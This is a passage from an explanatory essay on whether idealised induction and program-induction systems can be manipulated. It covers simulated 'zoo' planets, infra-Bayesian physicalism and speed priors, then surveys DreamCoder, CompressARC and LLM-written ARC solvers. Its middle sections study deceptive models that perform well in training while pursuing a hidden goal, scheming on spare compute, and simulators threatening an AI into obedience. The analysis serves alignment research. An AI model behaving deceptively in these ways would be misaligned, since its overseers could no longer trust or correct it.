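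Taylor argues that we might not be able to recognise these copies as fakes, because the aliens could use real planets. With so many galaxies in the universe, they could set some aside for "zoos", which would resemble planets where life evolved naturally, and use nanobots to influence events there. Suppose life like ours arises on one planet in a million, and aliens turn one planet in 1,000 into a zoo. Zoos then outnumber natural planets by 1,000 to 1. The aliens don't need to know our history. If zoo histories vary in the same way as natural ones, then in a large enough universe about 1,000 of every 1,001 planets with any given recording will be zoos.

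Taylor then asks whether the inductor could give more weight to planets whose decisions affect more of the universe, much as Matolcsi later proposed for the oracle. A natural planet can expand into space, but the aliens can stop a zoo from doing so. However, the designers would have to specify in advance which parts of the universe matter. If their measure overvalues some useless region, the aliens can give the zoos access to it and regain the weight. Taylor was pessimistic about getting the measure right before having a working inductor, and reports that Christiano was too.

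Kosoy replied that an agent with the right goals wouldn't need a separate measure of importance. If it cares about the consequences of its actions, and it would have much more influence on the real Earth than in a simulation, it will act as if it is on the real Earth. She recognised, and Taylor agreed, that this only moves the problem, because an AI might learn its goals by observing a human teacher, and aliens who can distort its predictions about the teacher can distort those goals.

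### Locating oneself by one's own code

Kosoy also suggested letting an agent refer to its own source code in few bits, so that "the place where this code runs" becomes a short pointer. She and Alexander Appel later developed a full theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, whose hypotheses describe the world from outside instead of through the agent's observations. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges its options by the worst case in the set.

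Each hypothesis combines beliefs about the physical world with beliefs about what programs output. Under the theory, a world runs a program if the physical world would look different depending on whether the program outputs 0 or 1. Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent whose code decides which hand to raise when it sees a red room. A hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room if the world it describes would look different depending on that decision.

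Kosoy and Appel designed the theory to work without bridge rules. Displaying our camera's recording in an easily described place would no longer gain anything, because a display doesn't run the agent's code. The number of copies doesn't matter either. Kosoy argues there is no good way to count them, since a computer that performs every step twice to catch errors could count as one copy or as two.

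Aliens can still run the agent's code, however, as they would on zoo planets. A trillion zoos would have no more influence than one, but a hypothesis could still include both the real Earth and a zoo, with the agent's code receiving different observations in each. Under the theory, neither would be the agent's one real location. The agent's actions would depend on how much it cared about the outcome in each, so designers would still have to give it the right goals.

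Important parts of the theory are unfinished. Kosoy and Appel had not yet proved that their agents learn better than Cartesian ones. Kosoy conjectures, but hasn't proved, that two such agents in the same world would come to agree, which would rule out disagreements like the one between the farmer and the oracle. The original theory also requires an agent's values to be monotonic, meaning that the agent can never prefer that a computation not take place. This is awkward because people do have such preferences, for instance that suffering should not occur. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) considers a version without this constraint.

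Kosoy adds that some Cartesian agents might discover physicalism as one of their hypotheses. That could make them less vulnerable to simulators, but the hypothesis might itself behave like an agent with its own goals, which would create a new danger.

### Embedded induction since late 2025

The framework of Meulemans and colleagues, in which agents predict their own actions, is the most developed recent attempt to combine universal induction with embedded agency. One of their theorems shows that a universal prior over whole universes links an agent's behaviour to its environment, whatever the reference language. A universe that contains several similar agents has a shorter description than one with unrelated agents, because its program can reuse the same code for each agent.

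This link could make one kind of manipulation worse. An agent that believes any departure from its current behaviour will lead to catastrophe never departs, so it never finds out that it is wrong. Meulemans and colleagues show that in their framework an agent can also take its own departure as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. For any fixed behaviour and environment, there are beliefs that make that behaviour look best. Such beliefs would be useful to simulators. Filan described a version of the attack in which simulators threaten something terrible if the AI ever deviates from their instructions, so it never tests the threat.

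Meulemans and colleagues do not claim to have solved every problem of embeddedness, and they leave out the possibility that an agent or its environment changes the agent's program. Their universes are still descriptions of one agent's stream of actions and observations. A hypothesis that begins with physics would still have to specify where in the world to find that stream, and Kosoy's objection to bridge rules would seem to apply.

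*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) starts with the environment instead. It models the world as a computation that can run any algorithm, including the agent, and uses it as the reference machine for measuring description length. If a predictor could measure length this way, describing a world with different physics would usually take extra bits, because our physics would need an interpreter to run it. Adversaria would lose much of its advantage if that advantage depended on an unusually convenient reference language, but would keep it if its laws were the same as ours, as in Dai's comparison. The predictor would also need to know its world's physics before learning anything from its data.

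## Penalising running time and varying the reference language

Researchers are still working out how to build a reasoner that understands its own place in the world. Two simpler repairs keep Solomonoff's framework and change only how it weighs programs. One penalises programs for running time, which should reduce the weight of any program that has to compute the history of a civilisation. The other makes the reference language hard to predict, so that no simulated world is guaranteed a short description.

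### Charging for time

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). It builds on a measure that Leonid Levin had introduced, in which a program pays for its length and for the logarithm of its running time:

Levin cost = length in bits + log₂(number of steps)

The Levin complexity of a string is the lowest total, among all programs that print it, of the program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes. An 8-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a total of 18 bits, and so does a 12-bit program that takes 64 steps.

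The logarithm comes from a schedule for running all programs at once. In phase i, a computer runs every program of up to i bits, allowing 2^(i−L) steps for a program of length L. In phase 20, each 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and each 15-bit program gets 32. A program finishes in the first phase whose number is at least its Levin cost. A version of this schedule computes every computable universe as fast as that universe's fastest program does, up to a constant factor.

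Schmidhuber assumed that whoever calculated our universe had limited resources. He therefore postulated that everything a computer can't produce within t steps by this method should have a total prior probability of 1/t. This is a substantial claim about the world. It implies, for instance, that the universe has at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting 1,000 times longer than it has so far, and that radioactive decay only looks random because a short, fast program generates it.

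Suppose that simulating a universe takes 10^120 steps and a fast approximation takes 10^15. The penalty for running time is about 400 bits for the simulation and about 50 bits for the approximation. The approximation can therefore be up to about 350 bits longer than the simulation and still have more weight.

But 350 bits is only 44 bytes. If a universe takes a few thousand bits to specify and the approximation takes a megabyte, the universe still scores better by millions of bits. More data can also cancel out the 350 bits, because the approximation loses weight on every bit that only the exact simulation predicts. Levin's formula penalises running time very lightly, adding just 10 bits for a program that runs a thousand times longer. A steeper penalty or a hard time limit would exclude simulated universes more reliably, and as nostalgebraist pointed out, people who need an answer before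 a deadline have to favour fast programs anyway.

### How well speed priors predict

For years nobody had shown that a speed prior predicts well, except on data that came from a similar prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved the first general bounds. They studied a variant that uses Levin's cost directly:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)) / time(p, x), over all programs p that print x.

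Their results cover data that a program can generate in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length. If the data involve no randomness, the number of wrong predictions grows at most with the logarithm of the length. Going from a million bits to a trillion roughly doubles the limit on wrong predictions. The limit for Solomonoff induction doesn't grow at all, but unlike this prior, the universal prior is uncomputable.

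For random data, the number of extra errors the variant makes over a predictor that knows the true probabilities grows no faster than the square root of n log n, where n is the number of bits. Ignoring constant factors, that is a few thousand extra errors in a million predictions. This bound requires a polynomial-time method that can estimate the source's probabilities to within a constant factor.

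Schmidhuber's original prior has a similar guarantee for data without randomness. Filan and colleagues left the random case open but suspected that the guarantee fails there. The original prior gives a program a weight of roughly 2^(−2 × length) divided by its running time, in effect counting its length twice. In the comparison with a simulated universe, each extra bit of length therefore divides the weight by four instead of two, so the fast approximation can be only about 175 bits longer.

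Neither prior is practical, because the known methods for approximating the original take exponential time in the worst case, and those for the variant take doubly exponential time, where the exponent grows exponentially. Filan and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method can approximate either prior to within a fixed percentage. The proof resembles Putnam's construction. If a fast method existed, a fast program could generate a sequence that the method predicts wrongly at every step, which would contradict the error bound's guarantee of few mistakes on such a sequence.

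Like Solomonoff's bound, these bounds allow one confident mistake at an important moment, so whether a speed prior is malign still depends on which programs have the most weight.

### Which programs the charge removes

The intended hypothesis, as Christiano described it, also simulates a universe, so the penalty on running time applies to it too. If our universe and the agents' world both take 10^120 steps, the penalty is about 400 bits for each program and their relative weights stay the same. On the rough figures used earlier, the agents' program was 4 to 14 bits shorter than the intended one. Each doubling of running time adds one bit to the penalty, so the agents' program would lose this lead if it took between 16 and 16,000 times as long to run as the intended one.

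It could easily take longer than that, since the agents have to compute something about our world from inside their own. However, their world might be much smaller than ours and take much less computation to run, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* allows that a world with very fast agents could still dominate a speed prior. If the agents also save 80 bits by considering only places with predictors, they can be about 10^24 times slower before the speed penalty cancels that saving.

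A steep enough penalty on running time would exclude both simulated universes and leave the approximations. Taylor hoped this might help with her zoo planets, because a hypothesis about zoos has to include the aliens who built them. But in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* she explains why she doesn't expect the speed prior to work. A program could contain the laws of physics and a general method for estimating the results of calculations that would take too long to run. It could then reason about how likely the Earth is to be a zoo without simulating the aliens' universe, and could be both short and fast.

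A reader objected that this program would still have to simulate the aliens to find out what they make the zoos display. The reader also couldn't see why "an Earth that aliens control" would get more weight than "an Earth that nobody controls". The first objection has some force, since general reasoning won't reveal the exact message. But a predictor can distort a decision without that message, as long as it predicts with confidence which way the aliens would try to influence the decision.

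Kosoy expects a capable reasoner to know that much, and she says in her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that the problem can affect speed priors. She illustrates it with a story in which seven wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid or a clump of seawater, and concludes from general reasoning about civilisations that simulators summoned it.

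Much depends on whether reasoning about simulators requires extra code. An ordinary model of the Earth with an added module for thinking about aliens is longer and slower than the model alone, so it has less weight. But if the best fast program is already a general reasoner, it may start thinking about simulators without any added code.

### Whether the smallest circuit can contain an agent

A fast program that reasons well might also have goals of its own. The program would contain this agent directly, so the agent would not need to evolve in a simulated world. Christiano posed a simplified version of this problem in a 2018 post, *Open question*, asking whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be an agent that predicts well only because doing so serves some other goal.

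A circuit here is a network of logic gates without loops, so each gate operates once. If a computation repeats a step a million times, the circuit needs a million copies of that step's gates. Minimising the number of gates therefore penalises computation much more severely than Levin's formula does.

Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit would be safe. An agent with a goal other than predicting well has to work out whether it should predict well. If it always concludes that it should during training, we could remove the gates that do this reasoning and wire in the answer "yes". The new circuit would be smaller and could not later switch to predicting badly on purpose.

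This is difficult to turn into a proof because a circuit's functions may be thoroughly entangled. In the worst case, somebody could have scrambled the circuit with cryptography, and no efficient procedure could then find the gates to remove, even if a smaller circuit exists. Christiano didn't think the question mattered much in itself, since almost all realistic learning methods also have a strong simplicity bias. He hoped working on it would produce ideas for harder problems.

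Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, argued in his 2019 post *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that the smallest circuit that does well across a set of tasks can be dangerous. The argument rests on two assumptions. First, for some set of tasks, which might all have the form "classify this image, given these training examples", the smallest such circuit works by searching for a good model and then running it. Second, on at least one of those tasks, the search finds a deceptive model, meaning one that performs well to serve some other goal and could later act against its user.

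Hubinger then combines the tasks into one task that begins by choosing one of them at random. Doing well on the combined task is the same as doing well on average across the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. When the dangerous task comes up, this circuit finds and runs the deceptive model. There is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

The construction works because the preference for small circuits applies only to the search, not to the model it finds. A quick search may try simple models first, and the simplest model that does well may be deceptive. Hubinger calls the missing step "forwarding the guarantee", which would require the smallest circuit to search only for other smallest circuits. He left open how to make it do so.

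One commenter pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it works equally well for any other property. It doesn't require the circuit to perform a search either. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, then the smallest circuit for some single task misbehaves too. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but said that the details about search explain why anyone should believe the assumptions.

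Another commenter doubted the first assumption. We use machine learning because we don't know how to write the finished program, but the smallest circuit could contain that program already. If minimising computation removes unnecessary scheming, it should also remove unnecessary searching. In the extreme case, the circuit could be a lookup table of the right answers.

Hubinger replied that a table grows with the number of tasks, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. If each answer takes 10,000 gates to store and a learner takes 5 million, the learner is smaller once there are more than 500 tasks. He also gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. There are infinitely many such functions, and it is hard to see how anything could beat a method that moves downhill. The commenter agreed that a table would fail there, but still expected direct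 rules of thumb to beat a general search.

So the first assumption is plausible for very varied tasks and doubtful for narrow ones. The second is close to the point in dispute, since it supposes that some efficient search produces a deceptive model. Hubinger concluded that a penalty on computation can't be a complete solution but might be part of one. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), he allowed that some speed prior might prevent deception.

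### Speed and simplicity together

In *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), Yonadav Shavit argued that a suitable mixture of the two preferences would usually favour honest programs. He compared three simplified designs that all contain the same general-purpose optimiser and the same knowledge of the world, so the lengths in the table exclude both.

| Program | What the code has to store | What it does on each run |
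|---|---|---|
| Honest | A routine that identifies the task's goal | Uses the routine, then does the task |
| Slow deceiver | A very simple goal of its own and a way to plan beyond the current task | Works out that it should please its trainers, works out what they want, then does the task |
| Fast deceiver | The honest program's routine, its own goal and a test for whether training is over | Runs the test, uses the routine, then does the task |

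The fast deceiver is longer and slower than the honest program, so it loses under any weighting of the penalties on length and running time. The slow deceiver takes longer to run than the honest program but may be shorter, because it rediscovers the trainers' goal each time instead of storing a routine for it. Whether it beats the honest program depends on how heavily running time is penalised relative to length.

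Levin's formula penalises running time far too lightly for this purpose. Suppose the honest program's routine takes 500 bits, while the deceiver's own goal and planning code take 60. The deceiver is then 440 bits shorter. If it takes 1,000 times as long to run, the formula adds a penalty of only 10 bits, so the deceiver keeps a 430-bit advantage. Shavit's argument therefore needs a much larger penalty on running time.

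He thought that it would be, because a program that rediscovers a fact by searching has to consider several wrong answers, and this tends to be penalised more than storing the right one. He cited chess software, where a few years of improvement in rules of thumb are worth an exponential increase in computing power. A search could in principle find a faster search, and repeating this could make rediscovery faster each time. He doubted this would happen, partly because he knew of no example in nature or human history, but he described his intuition as vague and asked others for evidence.

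Shavit suggested starting training with very little thinking time per action and gradually increasing it until performance is good enough. Both deceptive programs have to do the honest program's work and something extra, so the honest program should succeed first.

A commenter objected that a very capable optimiser could work out the trainers' goal almost instantly, which would make the slow deceiver's delay negligible. Shavit answered that an honest program could then work out the goal just as quickly and would no longer need to store the routine, so the deceiver would lose its advantage in length. The commenter eventually agreed that the deceiver must be either slower or more complex. Another critic was not persuaded, because the comparison treats the optimiser as a neutral part that can be given any goal, and nobody knows how to train such a part.

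*Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022*, a review of this literature, gives reasons to doubt that the training method would work on sufficiently varied tasks. The method would probably need too much computing power, and adding time in overly large steps could let an honest program and a deceiver both succeed at the same step. The review also describes forwarding as the central problem. A comparison of three finished programs doesn't show what an efficient search would find.

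The type of limit matters too. The review reports an argument by Paul Colognese that capping the maximum running time leaves a program spare time on easy inputs, which it could use for scheming. Penalising the average time discourages extra computation on every input. Neither method works well if the program keeps memory between runs, since it can then spread its planning over many runs. Shavit recognised this, and also accepted that a program might acquire a bad goal early in training and then protect it.

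### A language the agents can't foresee

According to Xu's figures, simulated agents save 20 to 30 bits by concentrating on users whose reference language suits the agents' world. An addendum to *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests making the language depend on very precise historical data. For example, a user could turn a month of minute-by-minute temperature readings into a number and use it to pick from a long list of languages. Agents would have to simulate the weather exactly to learn whether the choice favoured them.

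Without these savings, the agents' program would be 16 bits longer than the intended hypothesis and have about 1/65,000 of its weight. But the agents can still ignore every place where nobody uses a predictor, which may save them much more.

Xu notes that the proposal assumes precise history is hard to simulate, which may not be true for a civilisation with enormous computing power. It also assumes that different civilisations can't coordinate. If they can, one that happens to have a short description in the chosen language could act for the rest.

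The list of languages also has to be long. With only 1,000 languages, the agents lose at most about 10 bits by betting on one. For them to lose 20 to 30 bits, the list must contain between a million and a billion languages, all sensible enough to predict with.

The method has a further weakness if the predictor sees the data that determine the language. In the example, the temperature readings would then be part of the record that the agents have to imitate. They could generate many plausible months of weather and display only those that select a language they like. This would miss most users, but the agents could influence the ones they reached, so they would recover their savings. With enough civilisations, almost any language on the list would suit at least one of them. The method seems to work only if the predictor never sees the readings and can't infer them.

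### When a bad language does lasting damage

A randomly chosen language could also be bad for reasons unrelated to simulated agents. For a pure predictor without a time penalty, the damage is limited, because changing the language changes the bound on total errors by only a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an agent that acts on its predictions has no such guarantee.

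They studied Hutter's AIXI, which tries to maximise its expected reward. A prior counts as universal here if it gives some weight to every environment in a broad class that includes all computable ones. One can therefore scale down all the weights in a universal prior, give the freed weight to any one environment in the class, and still have a universal prior.

Leike and Hutter used this freedom to construct what they call a dogmatic prior. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, AIXI's current routine gives 0.5 per step, and a different action would give 1. The prior puts 99% of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while AIXI keeps to the routine, but gives a reward of 0 forever after any departure. AIXI then expects at most 0.01 per step from trying something else, so it never does, and never learns that the other action is better. Such a prior exists for any computable routine,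 and AIXI follows the routine as long as the routine's expected rewards don't fall too close to zero.

Another of their constructions makes AIXI indifferent between all actions for its lifetime of m steps. Every program in the reference language begins with m arbitrary bits, which determine whether the machine reverses each of AIXI's actions before the environment receives it. Averaged over all possible bits, every action has the same expected result. Leike and Hutter admit that this language is unnatural, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer. The dogmatic prior is more worrying because it needs only one hypothesis with too much weight, and simulated agents who make threats might supply one.

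The choice of prior also affects what counts as good performance. A standard measure of an agent's intelligence sums its rewards across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. If that prior differs from AIXI's own, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Extra exploration or optimism about untried actions can alleviate the problem, but with a dogmatic prior, both require the agent to try actions that it believes will almost certainly end in disaster.

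## What present program-induction systems share with the ideal

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, but since the earliest days of AI people have built program-induction systems, which search for a program that explains some examples. Microsoft Excel includes a simple form of program induction. If a user types "A.T." next to "Alan Turing", Excel can find a program that also turns "Grace Hopper" into "G.H."

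Such a system needs a language for writing candidate programs, a prior that makes some programs more probable than others, a search procedure that generates candidates, and a way to score them. Scoring is simple when the examples are exact, because a program either reproduces them or fails. If no program fits perfectly, the system can add the program's length in bits to the number of bits needed to correct its errors, and prefer the program with the lowest total. This is the minimum description length principle, a practical relative of Solomonoff's rule.

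### DreamCoder and its growing library

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns its own programming language. The system builds programs from a library of functions, which at first contains only basic operations. The shorter a program is in the current language, the higher its prior probability. The system repeats a cycle of three phases, loosely modelled on waking and sleeping.

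In the waking phase, DreamCoder tries to solve a batch of tasks. A neural network estimates from each task's examples which functions a solution will use. Until time runs out, the system generates programs from most to least probable according to that estimate and tests each one. It keeps up to five programs that work.

In the abstraction phase, it looks for code that several solutions share, and adds a piece of code to the library if this reduces the following total:

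length of the library + length of all the solutions when rewritten to use it

Suppose five solutions each contain the same 40-bit piece of code, which takes up 200 bits in total. Storing the code once takes 40 bits, and referring to it five times at 7 bits each takes 35, so the total falls by 125 bits. Shared code can be hard to spot. One of DreamCoder's programs doubled every number in a list, and another subtracted one from every number. There were about 10^14 ways to rewrite them, and among these the system found a version in which both use a common function that applies a given operation to each element.

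In the dreaming phase, DreamCoder assembles random programs from its library and runs them to create new problems. It solves these and trains the neural network on the solutions, along with solutions to the real tasks.

After six rounds, DreamCoder took under ten minutes to find a list-sorting program with five function calls. In the original language, the same program has 32 calls, and a brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find it. Given ten minutes for each of 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards. It also learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples. Training usually took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. The most demanding experiment started from a few operations of 1959 Lisp and took about five days on 64 processors to solve 20 introductory programming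 exercises.

DreamCoder in effect adapts its reference language to the problems it is given. By the invariance theorem, the choice of language changes description lengths by at most a constant, which enough data will outweigh. But when search time is limited, that constant can determine whether the system finds a program that solves the problem.

### Solving puzzles by compression

Much of the later work uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set from 2025, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about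 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search over hand-written operations.

Ferré (2025), in *MADIL*, applied the description-length principle more literally. A MADIL program breaks the input grid into parts, such as a background colour and a shape, and builds the output grid from them. The system looks for the program with the lowest value of:

length of the program + length of the examples, given the program

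The first term covers the program's size, the choice among programs of that size, and any constants in the program. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021), about a forerunner of MADIL, gives figures for one puzzle, with each example counted ten times. The initial program, which captures no pattern, takes 18 bits and leaves 12,359 bits of examples to encode, while the solution takes 127 bits and leaves 1,711. MADIL starts from such an empty program and refines it step by step, guided by how much each change shortens the total. The search takes under a minute on one processor, but it explores few alternatives, and MADIL solved only 7% of the puzzles in the 2024 competition.

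*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes a system, CompressARC, whose aim is very close to Solomonoff's. Ideally, it would find the shortest program that prints an entire puzzle, including the missing answer. The program may print any answer, but the shortest one should continue the pattern in the rest of the puzzle. Since an exhaustive search is infeasible, CompressARC uses a single program template, which contains a small neural network and has blanks for the network's 76,000 weights and two random seeds. The first seed produces noise, which the network turns into probabilities for the colour of each cell. The second seed picks colours according to those probabilities, and must be chosen so that the known grids come out exactly right. The better the network's predictions, the shorter this second seed can be.

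CompressARC estimates the seeds' lengths with smooth formulas instead of writing the seeds out. It reduces the total by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to all the adjustable numbers. The total treats everything except the seeds as a constant, including the weights, so CompressARC minimises only part of the program's length. Even at one bit each, the weights would take up more space than most puzzles.

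The system trains only on the puzzle it is solving, for 2,000 steps, or about 20 minutes. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the competitions, reports that the system scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. In one puzzle, the colour of each box depends on its direction from the centre. After training, the noise for this puzzle encoded the positions of the lines between the boxes and a table of colours and directions.

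### Programs written by language models

Many recent systems get their candidate programs from a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, tested open models on ARC-AGI-2 under competition conditions, which allow twelve hours on four graphics cards. A model with 27 billion parameters first reasons about a puzzle for up to 56,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes an answer. It then expresses the rule as a Python function. The system runs this function on the examples, limited to ten seconds of processor time and one gigabyte of memory. If the function reproduces every example, its output takes precedence over the written answer. This system scored 44%, and a larger model with a tool for checking programs scored 57%.

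Models without those limits have done better. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had the best score in February 2026, 84.6%, according to Imbue (2026), a company that has tried evolving LLM-written programs on these puzzles.

Berman replaced Python with English in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. An LLM writes instructions for solving a puzzle, and other copies of the LLM carry them out on the examples. The most accurate instructions become the starting point for the next round, with up to 40 candidates per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a regularly updated survey, reports that this system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 a puzzle, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The survey also covers Pang's system, which keeps a library of programs, as DreamCoder does. It stored 538 programs from 1,000 training puzzles, which reduced LLM calls from 36 to 10 per puzzle. It scored 77.1%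 on ARC-AGI-1 at $3.97 a puzzle.

LLMs can also write world models, which are programs that compute what will happen after a given action. An agent can use one to try out plans before acting. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, gave an LLM recordings of two Atari games, each under 1,000 frames long. The LLM wrote hundreds of small Python programs, called experts, that each capture one regularity, such as that touching a skull kills the player. PoE-World combines them by multiplication:

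probability of the next state ∝ Π (probability according to expert i)^(weight of expert i)

An expert with a weight of zero has no effect. PoE-World adjusts the weights to fit the recording and deletes experts whose weights are too low. Its model of Montezuma's Revenge, a game of platforms, ladders and keys, had more than 4,000 lines of code. A planning agent using this model collected the first key, which a standard learning method without a world model had not done after 20 million steps. But on frames from random play, PoE-World predicted the whole next state correctly only 31% of the time.

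*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes LLM-written programs for two simpler games, tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, that predicted the results of moves with 100% accuracy. Combined with a search over possible moves, the Connect Four program beat the same LLM playing directly by 29 games to 1. The experiments cost about $2 in total.

In newer systems, the LLM also manages the process. In *Schema* (2026), the LLM controls when to revise the program, test it and plan with it. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to a small LLM that works out each game by writing and running Python.

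### Checking the requirements

Piriyakulkij and colleagues describe Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, as mathematically related to their own work. But the malign prior argument requires more than a mathematical relation to AIXI. The language must be able to express a universe, and programs must be allowed to run long enough for agents to evolve in it. The search must find the shortest program overall. The intended hypothesis must need a long pointer, since otherwise the agents' program has little chance of being shorter. Finally, someone must use the output to make a decision that the agents would want to influence.

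| Requirement | DreamCoder | CompressARC | LLM-written Python for ARC | PoE-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language can express a universe | Yes, if it includes recursion | No, one fixed network | Yes | Yes |
| Enough running time | No | No, a fixed computation | No, ten seconds | No, planning needs fast predictions |
| Search finds the shortest program | Only if it is very short | No, small local changes | No, the LLM chooses candidates | No, the LLM chooses candidates |
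| Costly pointer | No | No | No | No, a detector supplies the objects |
| Decision worth influencing | No | No | No | No, only moves in a game |

CompressARC does not meet even the first requirement. Liao and Gu would have preferred a more general design, such as a neural Turing machine, which gives a network a separate memory to read and write. They rejected it because gradient descent works poorly on such machines.

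Not needing a long pointer matters most for puzzles. A program for an ARC puzzle receives the input grid directly, so it doesn't have to find the grid somewhere in a universe. Ferré describes a puzzle solved by cropping the grid, recolouring it and mirroring it twice. With 100 operations to choose from, these four steps take about 27 bits. A 128-bit program for a world with agents would be 101 bits longer, even before the agents chose a target. It would therefore have less than 10^-30 of the intended program's weight, and unlimited computing power would not change this.

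PoE-World's data come from a larger world, but its programs receive a list of objects with positions and speeds rather than raw pixels. The list comes from a detector that the researchers adapted by hand to each game.

The last two requirements depend on how people use a system, so a system could meet them without any advance in program induction. For example, someone could give a world-model system years of raw readings from an electricity grid and use its predictions to decide when to shut down power stations. The intended hypothesis might then need a long pointer, and the decisions would matter. The limits on running time and search would be the main remaining obstacles to simulated agents.

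### A program of twenty tokens

A language with 100 primitives has 100^20, or 10^40, programs that are 20 tokens long, so picking out one takes log₂(10^40), or about 133 bits. This is slightly more than the 128 bits that Xu guessed for a simple world with agents and an output channel. Program length therefore doesn't exclude such a world if the primitives are well suited to describing it. Twenty tokens is not especially long, since DreamCoder's sorting program has 32 function calls in its original language.

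Suppose each program may run for 10^9 steps, roughly what Python can do in ten seconds. In the Game of Life, activity spreads by at most one cell per generation in each direction, so a pattern that starts in an eight-by-eight block could be about 1,800 cells wide after 900 generations. A program that updates every cell in this growing area would by then have made about a billion updates and used up its time, even at one step per update. One well-known five-cell pattern takes 1,103 generations to settle down, and evolving intelligent life would presumably take vastly longer. Because the area keeps growing, a thousand times as many steps would allow only ten times as many generations with this method.

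The search would almost certainly never reach the program anyway. For comparison with DreamCoder, Ellis and colleagues ran a plain enumeration for 24 hours on each task, testing up to 400 million programs. In the 100-primitive language, that many programs would include every one of up to four tokens and about 3% of those with five. Since 400 million is about 2^29, a day's search covers programs of up to about 29 bits. At the same speed, testing every 20-token program would take about 7 × 10^28 years. A computer a thousand times as fast would extend the daily search by only 10 bits, or one and a half tokens.

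A learned library can help a system find much longer programs, as it did for sorting. But DreamCoder adds code to its library because that code shortens solutions to earlier tasks, so it would find a program that simulates a world only if most of the necessary code had already been useful for something else.

Better search methods could make the simulated world easier to find, but a limit on running time would still exclude it. Neither the time limit nor the difficulty of search rules out a compact program that contains a goal-directed reasoner from the start instead of evolving one, but nobody has shown how to write such a program in close to 133 bits.

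### Short programs that do the wrong thing

Program induction can also go wrong without any simulated agents, because the shortest program that fits the examples may compute something other than what the user meant.

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for programs that reproduce people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles. They had an LLM propose small edits to a correct program, and kept an edited program if it gave the same wrong answer as the person. They found such programs for about half of the wrong answers. For puzzles with a correct program written by a human, the edited programs were 19% shorter on average. The method itself causes some shortening, but programs edited in the same way to give the right answer were only 5% shorter.

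In one puzzle, a framed picture has coloured cells scattered around it. The solver has to try all eight rotations and reflections of the picture and choose the one that agrees with those cells. Programs that always mirror the picture, or always turn it upside down, reproduced two common wrong answers. These programs omitted fourteen lines of the correct program because they fixed the choice in advance.

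Most of the edited programs fail on at least one of the puzzle's examples, so a system that checks the examples would reject them. But LeGris and colleagues estimate that 1.7% of the wrong answers they reproduced came from programs that fit every example. In these cases the examples don't determine the rule, and a preference for short programs can favour the wrong one. Reasoning models made similar errors, and their reasoning effort predicted how much they simplified.

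Checking a program against the examples catches fewer errors than one might hope. In one of Nguyen and Trinh's experiments, an LLM made 344 attempts at puzzles and wrote a program after each. Of these programs, 98 reproduced every example, but 22 of those gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In a later experiment, 10 of 37 such programs were wrong. The LLM wasn't trying to write the shortest program, so a preference for brevity can't explain all these failures.

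The organisers of the 2025 Google Code Golf Championship asked for the shortest possible Python program for each of 400 ARC puzzles. Moffitt (2025), in *ARC-GEN*, explains that they expected many entrants to store the answers, for instance inside one huge integer, instead of programming the rule. A three-by-three grid with ten possible colours takes about 30 bits to store, so four such answers take about 120 bits, while a rule that needs 100 characters of Python takes 800. With more than about 27 answers, the rule is shorter than the stored answers. The organisers generated 100,000 extra examples, hundreds for each puzzle, so that stored answers would be too long to win.

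World models can have the same fault. According to *VisualPatchWorld* (2026), LLM-written programs for continuous motion often predict a single step well but contain the wrong qualitative law. Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared PoE-World with an earlier system, WorldCoder, whose model of Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines. That model left out the rules for platforms and ladders, so it predicted that the player could "fly", and it included an ability to fire bullets that the game doesn't have. These errors came partly from failing to fit the data, because WorldCoder predicted only 75% of the moving objects' attributes correctly on the recording it had learned from, compared with 93% for PoE-World.

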